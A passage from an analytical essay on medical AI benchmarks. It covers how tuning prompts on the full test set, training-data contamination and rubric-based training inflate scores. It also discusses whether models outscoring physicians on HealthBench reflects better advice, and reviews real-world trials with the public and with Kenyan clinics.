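| 1.0.39 | Newer reasoning model | 50.6 | 59.4 |
| 1.0.40 | Whole conversation passed to the system | 58.5 | 66.0 |
| 1.0.41 | Filter for poor search results | 57.8 | 67.4 |
| 1.0.50 | All agents run together | 61.7 | 67.7 |
| 1.0.53 | Answers limited to 3,000 characters | 62.7 | 65.9 |

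The score rose by 11.2 points under GPT-5.4. More than half of the gain came with version 1.0.40, mainly because the system began receiving the earlier messages in each conversation. This improvement should carry over to any test with follow-up questions, and to real use.

Other changes are harder to interpret. Cruz and Rey-Blanco examined which criteria the system failed and found that most of the lost points required specialist knowledge. They then wrote specialist prompts for gastroenterology, ophthalmology and neurology, because an analysis of the benchmark showed the most room for improvement there. A general practice with few eye patients might have chosen other specialties.

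Some facts in the prompts also appear in the rubrics. The safety check includes the risk of bone damage from dental work after chemoradiotherapy and a change in the American Heart Association's advice on preventing heart-valve infection. Cruz and Rey-Blanco list both among the facts that rubrics required in tasks where MDIA scored zero. This doesn't show that they copied the facts from the rubrics, and both are useful for a clinical system to know. But including them in a prompt is weak evidence that the system knows the thousands of comparable facts that the benchmark doesn't test.

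Choosing the best of several versions also inflates the result. If the eight versions in the table were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of about one point, the highest score would be about 1.4 points too high on average. The last change added only 1.1 points under GPT-5.4 and lowered the score by 1.9 under Gemini, so a developer who used Gemini would have kept version 1.0.50.

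Cruz and Rey-Blanco now test every change to a prompt or model on the full benchmark before adopting it, because small trials had misled them. The template in version 1.0.38 scored 3.4 points better on 50 tasks but 2.5 points worse on all 525. Testing on the full benchmark guards against noise, but they use all the tasks to make decisions, so none remain to measure how well the final system handles new ones.

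The 62.7 is therefore a fair measure of MDIA's performance on these tasks, but it probably overestimates how MDIA would score on new tasks of the same kind. Reserving half the tasks for a single final test would have given a less biased estimate but raised the standard error from 2.3 points to about 3.3.

### Public questions in training data

Test questions often enter training data by accident. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues searched their 600,361 training examples for runs of words that also appeared in their tests, and removed 4,197 examples. Most of those removed came from two exam collections, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. This kind of search can miss translated or reworded questions.

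It also protects only the tests that a developer plans to run. The same training data draws on HealthSearchQA and LiveQA, which supply 3,177 of MedLFQA's 4,948 questions (64%), so a MedLFQA test of these models would include many questions they were trained on. Testers can discover this because Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues publish their data, but nobody outside the company can check a model whose training data is secret.

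A leaked rubric does more damage than a leaked question because a model trained on the rubric may learn what earns points on that question, such as mentioning a certain 2004 study. A model trained on the question alone still has to determine what a good answer contains.

Researchers who openly train on HealthBench hold part of it back for testing. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained on 4,000 randomly chosen conversations and tested on the other 1,000. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained on conversations outside HealthBench Hard and tested on Hard. Such a split shows whether a model can handle new conversations, but not whether it can satisfy a different group of physicians, because the criteria in both parts come from the same project. The problem is greatest with HealthBench Consensus, whose 34 criteria recur across thousands of conversations, so even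 a new conversation tests behaviour the model was trained on. *RubricsTree* (2026) used Consensus for both training and testing.

### Held-out criteria, private sets and fresh questions

Keeping some criteria out of training is the easiest defence, and it revealed the fall in Qwen3-4B's score from 54.1 to 26.0. It works best when the held-out criteria test something the training criteria don't, such as whether urgent advice comes first. It stops working once developers use the held-out criteria to choose between versions, as Cruz and Rey-Blanco did with whole held-out tasks.

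A private test set prevents direct training on its questions, but outsiders can't check its grading criteria for mistakes. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* calls for transparent evaluation, especially when parts of a benchmark are hidden.

Keeping the questions secret also gives less protection the more the set is used. A developer who can submit many versions of a model can still pick the one that scored highest by chance, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. The organization that holds the set would have to limit submissions and replace questions from time to time.

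Questions that physicians write after a model's training has ended avoid both kinds of leak. EvidenceAgentBench comes close by basing its rubrics on recent Cochrane reviews. The main obstacle is cost. At K-QA's rate of $147 per answered question, each set of 500 new questions would cost about $73,500, not including the cost of checking the grader on them. A new set may also be easier or harder than the last, so testers would have to run older models on it too to tell whether a newer model had improved.

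## What a score above the physicians' shows

Training a model on rubrics teaches it to write answers that earn points. The physicians in the comparison may have had no such training, so a model can outscore them without giving better advice.

### How the physicians' answers were made

A physician baseline is the score that physicians' answers receive on a benchmark. K-QA has no useful physician baseline because it grades other answers against its physicians' answers. For other benchmarks, physicians wrote their answers under varying conditions.

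For HealthBench, some physicians wrote answers without AI and others edited models' answers, according to DHInsights' *OpenAI creates HealthBench, a tool to evaluate healthcare AI chat models* (2025). For HealthBench Professional, physicians answered tasks in their own specialty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a third comparison, in which other physicians, rather than a model, judged the answers.

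| Comparison | Time and sources | Intended reader | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2 (2023) | Unlimited time | A lay person, but no particular patient | Physicians, on fixed axes |
| HealthBench (2025) | No AI, or a model's answer to edit | The patient or clinician in a simulated conversation | GPT-4.1, with a rubric |
| HealthBench Professional (2026) | Unlimited time and web access | Usually another clinician | GPT-5.4, with a rubric |
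| ChatGPT comparison (2026) | Unlimited time and internet access, but no AI | A person asking ChatGPT about health | A separate panel of physicians |

The physicians had unlimited time, so haste doesn't explain their scores. But a physician can't learn which details will earn points from extra time or a search engine. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT comparison lists the resources physicians could use but doesn't mention any guidance on how the panel would judge their answers. Press reports on the two HealthBench baselines don't mention showing physicians any criteria either.

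### Physicians edit the models' answers

The editing experiment tested whether physicians could improve a model's answers. When physicians edited answers from September 2024 models, the edited answers scored higher than the originals, and answers that physicians wrote unaided scored lowest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. With GPT-4.1 and o3, from April 2025, editing no longer raised the score.

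DHInsights reports instead that physician-written answers beat the older models' answers. It probably counts the edited answers as physician-written, which would reconcile the two accounts. Both report that the physicians' advantage had disappeared by April 2025.

The newer answers may already have been so good that physicians had little to add. But HealthBench's scoring also doesn't reward some useful edits. In the earlier buspirone example, deleting the false sentence about grapefruit juice would have made the answer safer without changing its rubric score. Cutting a rambling answer down to its main advice could have lowered its score.

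Some physicians may also have trusted the newer answers too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a 2026 study, gives some reason to suspect this. In the study, 46 licensed physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about dermatology questions with a model's help. The model's answers or citations were wrong on some questions, but the invitation did not mention this. The physicians became more accurate overall but sometimes relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

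OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by asking other physicians to compare each edited answer with the original, without telling them which was which. If they preferred the edited answers, the problem would be in the criteria or the grader.

### The gap on HealthBench Professional

On HealthBench Professional, physicians scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. Cruz and Rey-Blanco reproduce these figures from OpenAI's paper, and they match the chart in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Gemini 3.1 Pro was level with the physicians, and Grok 4.20 was well behind them.

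GPT-5.4's lead of 4.4 points over the physicians could be due to chance. MDIA's score on the same tasks had a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the physicians' and GPT-5.4's scores had independent standard errors of that size, the standard error of the gap would be about 3.3 points. The true figure may be smaller, because both answered the same tasks. ChatGPT for Clinicians' lead of 15.3 points is too large to attribute to chance.

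Both leads are more impressive because OpenAI chose many tasks that had been hard for its own models, not for physicians. On a random sample of the original conversations, the models would probably have led by more.

The 15.3 points don't show that ChatGPT for Clinicians is better at diagnosis, because most of its gain over plain GPT-5.4 came from writing tasks. A hospital would need the physicians' score for each kind of task to know where the chatbot outscored them.

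### From more points to better advice

In a narrowly worded conclusion about the original HealthBench, OpenAI said that its models "outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark". To conclude that a model gives better medical answers than a physician, one also has to assume that the criteria capture what matters, that the physicians were trying to meet them, that the grader doesn't favor one style of answer, and that the cases resemble medical practice.

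Many of the points on HealthBench Professional are probably for details that a good answer can leave out. Specialists with unlimited time earned fewer than half of the points. They could have missed that much essential advice, since the tasks were chosen for difficulty, but that is less likely. Similarly, in ClinConsensus, physicians met only about a third of the criteria that other physicians had written. An extra ten points for a model could therefore come from a crucial warning or from several optional remarks.

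Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object to using expert opinion as the standard, even when the experts agree. They compare medical AI with clinical trials criticized in the 1990s for measuring the level of a substance in the blood instead of deaths from heart disease. A treatment could improve the blood level without reducing deaths. Kaul and Khurshid argue that researchers should evaluate models against what happened to real patients after treatment. They add that a model better than any expert is hard to recognize when expert opinion is treated as the truth, because an answer that improves on the experts' view would lose points.

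Like the objection in *GAPS* that criteria lack evidence, this argument applies better to criteria about treatment than to those about communication.

Treating a score above the physicians' as a sign of greater knowledge assumes that the physicians were trying to meet the criteria. A physician who answers a colleague's question may give only the recommendation, because the colleague can ask for more. If the rubric also awards points for the alternatives, the monitoring plan and the supporting trial, the short answer loses points for information the physician knew but left out, as well as for anything they didn't know.

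*Cura 1T* (2026) shows how much a score can depend on this kind of habit. Its base model, Kimi-K2.6, scored 50.3 on HealthBench Professional and lost points mostly by omitting content the rubrics required, not by making mistakes they penalized. Picking the best of several answers hardly helped, because the best scored close to the average. The developers then trained the model on examples that targeted such omissions, and its score eventually rose to 66.2.

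That gain of 15.9 points is slightly larger than ChatGPT for Clinicians' lead over physicians. Some of it may reflect new medical knowledge, but the training was aimed at what the model left out. Physicians might also gain a good deal from studying a few rubrics from other tasks before they wrote. (Showing them the rubric for the task itself would give away the answer.)

OpenAI's models have had far more feedback than that. By June 2026 physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for the company, which turns their comments into rubrics and uses the work to improve ChatGPT. This is a reasonable way to build a useful product, but it means the comparison is between a system shaped by years of such feedback and physicians doing an unfamiliar task. According to The Decoder, OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions.

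Comparing the model's score with the physicians' assumes that the grader is neutral between their styles. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 graded both its own answers and the physicians'. Cruz and Rey-Blanco cite earlier research in which models favoured text from their own family. Good overall agreement between the grader and physicians doesn't rule out such a preference.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether a model grader exaggerates the benefit of AI. The study compared clinic visits in Nairobi with and without a GPT-4o assistant for the clinician. Independent physicians who rated the records found 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI, while GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer. For diagnostic errors, the reductions were 16% and 19%. GPT-4.1 may have detected errors that the physicians missed,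 or it may count as errors the same things GPT-4o does. If a grader inflated ChatGPT's lead on HealthBench Professional to a similar degree, correcting for this would shrink the lead but not eliminate it.

HealthBench Professional's cases only partly resemble practice. The conversations are real, but they are with a chatbot, and more than a third come from physicians who were trying to make it fail. In a clinic, a physician can examine the patient, read the chart, order a test and change the plan at the next visit. The benchmark allows only one written reply. That is close to how a physician answers a colleague's written question, but it may exclude the physician's most useful skill when the patient has chest pain.

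Given these objections, a lead in points could have several causes, and we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed. The objections don't show that the physicians' answers were better.

### The developer sets the test

OpenAI wrote the instructions for HealthBench Professional and chose its tasks, grader and length penalty. It then reported that its own product came first. These choices could favour its models without any cheating, because a company that considers a certain kind of answer helpful will tend to train its models to give such answers and to reward them in its tests.

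OpenAI has published the benchmark's data, so outsiders can inspect the criteria and run other models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also points to external evaluations such as Stanford's MedHELM, where its models rank at the top. Those rankings support the claim that OpenAI's models outperform other companies' models, but not that they outperform physicians.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that OpenAI has not released the individual answers from ChatGPT for Clinicians, the grader's explanations or confidence intervals. They wanted to grade those answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro as well as GPT-5.4 but could not. They also have an interest in the dispute because they sell a competing system, but publishing the answers would let people with no stake in the result check it.

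### When physicians do the judging

Defenders of the scores can reply that physicians also prefer the models' answers when no rubric or model grader is involved. In 2023, physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those written by other physicians on eight of nine axes. In OpenAI's ChatGPT comparison, a panel reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above the physicians' for accuracy, completeness, communication and other qualities. The panel also found fewer responses from the model than from the physicians that missed a warning sign, ignored local healthcare conditions or failed to ask for needed information.

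This is good evidence against the idea that the models lead only because of the rubrics or a biased grader. The other objections remain, because the physicians who wrote the answers were still doing an unfamiliar task and the judges still saw only text. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the panel knew who had written each answer. Even without names, a judge could often guess who wrote an answer from its length and layout.

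Another result from OpenAI depends less on style. On 355 examples, three doctors each specified the correct sources, and ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than human doctors did. Finding the right source is an advantage in research tasks, but the advice based on it can still be wrong.

A contested study in *Nature Medicine*, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, 2026), makes a different claim, that general models do better than products made for clinicians. One reviewer of the first version accepted that the finding "may be directionally correct" but saw fundamental flaws in the design and the conclusions. The final version may have addressed some of these complaints.

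Even if the finding is right, it only ranks AI systems against each other. It can help a hospital choose between products, but it can't show that any of them beats a physician. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) describes the heated debate that followed and treats the effect on patients as the more critical question.

### The public with three chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether a model's medical knowledge reaches the people who use it. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought were relevant.

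The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Each group contributed 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with the models' conversations with participants.

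| Model | Chose the right course of action, given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action just as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

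Participants therefore lost much of the benefit of the models' knowledge in two steps. First, the models named a relevant condition less often in conversation, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Second, participants often failed to use a correct suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose were not much more likely to be correct.

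The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether two common types of test would have predicted these results. On MedQA questions about the same conditions, some models scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%. When GPT-4o played the patient in simulated conversations, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. The simulated results for each scenario were also unrelated to how often real participants named a relevant condition in it.

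The study did not test whether HealthBench scores predict success. They might predict it better than MedQA scores do, because some HealthBench criteria reward asking for missing information, which would help with the first step. A newer model that asks better questions and ends with one clear recommendation might also recover some of the loss. But no benchmark that scores only the model's text measures how participants use the advice.

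All three models also date from 2024, and people may behave differently when they are actually ill. The results don't measure how much a 2026 model helps, but they show that a model can be capable of answering correctly while its users do no better than people with a search engine.

### GPT-4o in Kenyan clinics

A clinician should be better than a member of the public at recognizing good advice. Korom and colleagues studied AI Consult, an assistant that runs in the background of the patient record at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. GPT-4o checks the clinician's notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. If the signal is red, the clinician must read the warning before continuing but still makes the decision.

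Staff of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study, which covered 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. By the physicians' ratings, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Patients' reports differed much less between the groups. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with AI were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

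A later randomized trial at Penda used patients' health as its main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports on 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who have less training than physicians and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers access to AI Consult and left it switched off for the other 51. AI Consult again used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

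ReachMD reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the tool improved the clinicians' notes and treatment plans. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* also describes the tool as safe.

The trial was too small to show whether better decisions made a difference to patients. With groups of roughly equal size, the gap between failure rates of 2.2% and 2.0% is about ten patients. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with AI to 0.8 more, and allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician would widen it. The tool could therefore have prevented nearly one failure in five, or caused some, without the trial detecting it. Epocrates reports that detecting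 modest gains in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

Most patients in primary care recover within two weeks whatever the clinician does, so even an important improvement may affect few of them. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public that the tool had led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. One such case hardly changes an average over thousands of visits, even though it matters a great deal to the family.

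Both Kenyan studies tested whether clinicians do better with a model's help, which is closer to how a hospital would use one. Neither compared a chatbot's answers with a physician's. GPT-4o is an old model that scored only 32% on HealthBench, so a stronger one might help more.

Repeating Bean and colleagues' experiment with several current models whose HealthBench scores differ widely would be a cheaper way to test whether the scores predict such benefits. If people made better decisions with the higher-scoring models, that would be some evidence that higher scores matter outside the benchmark.
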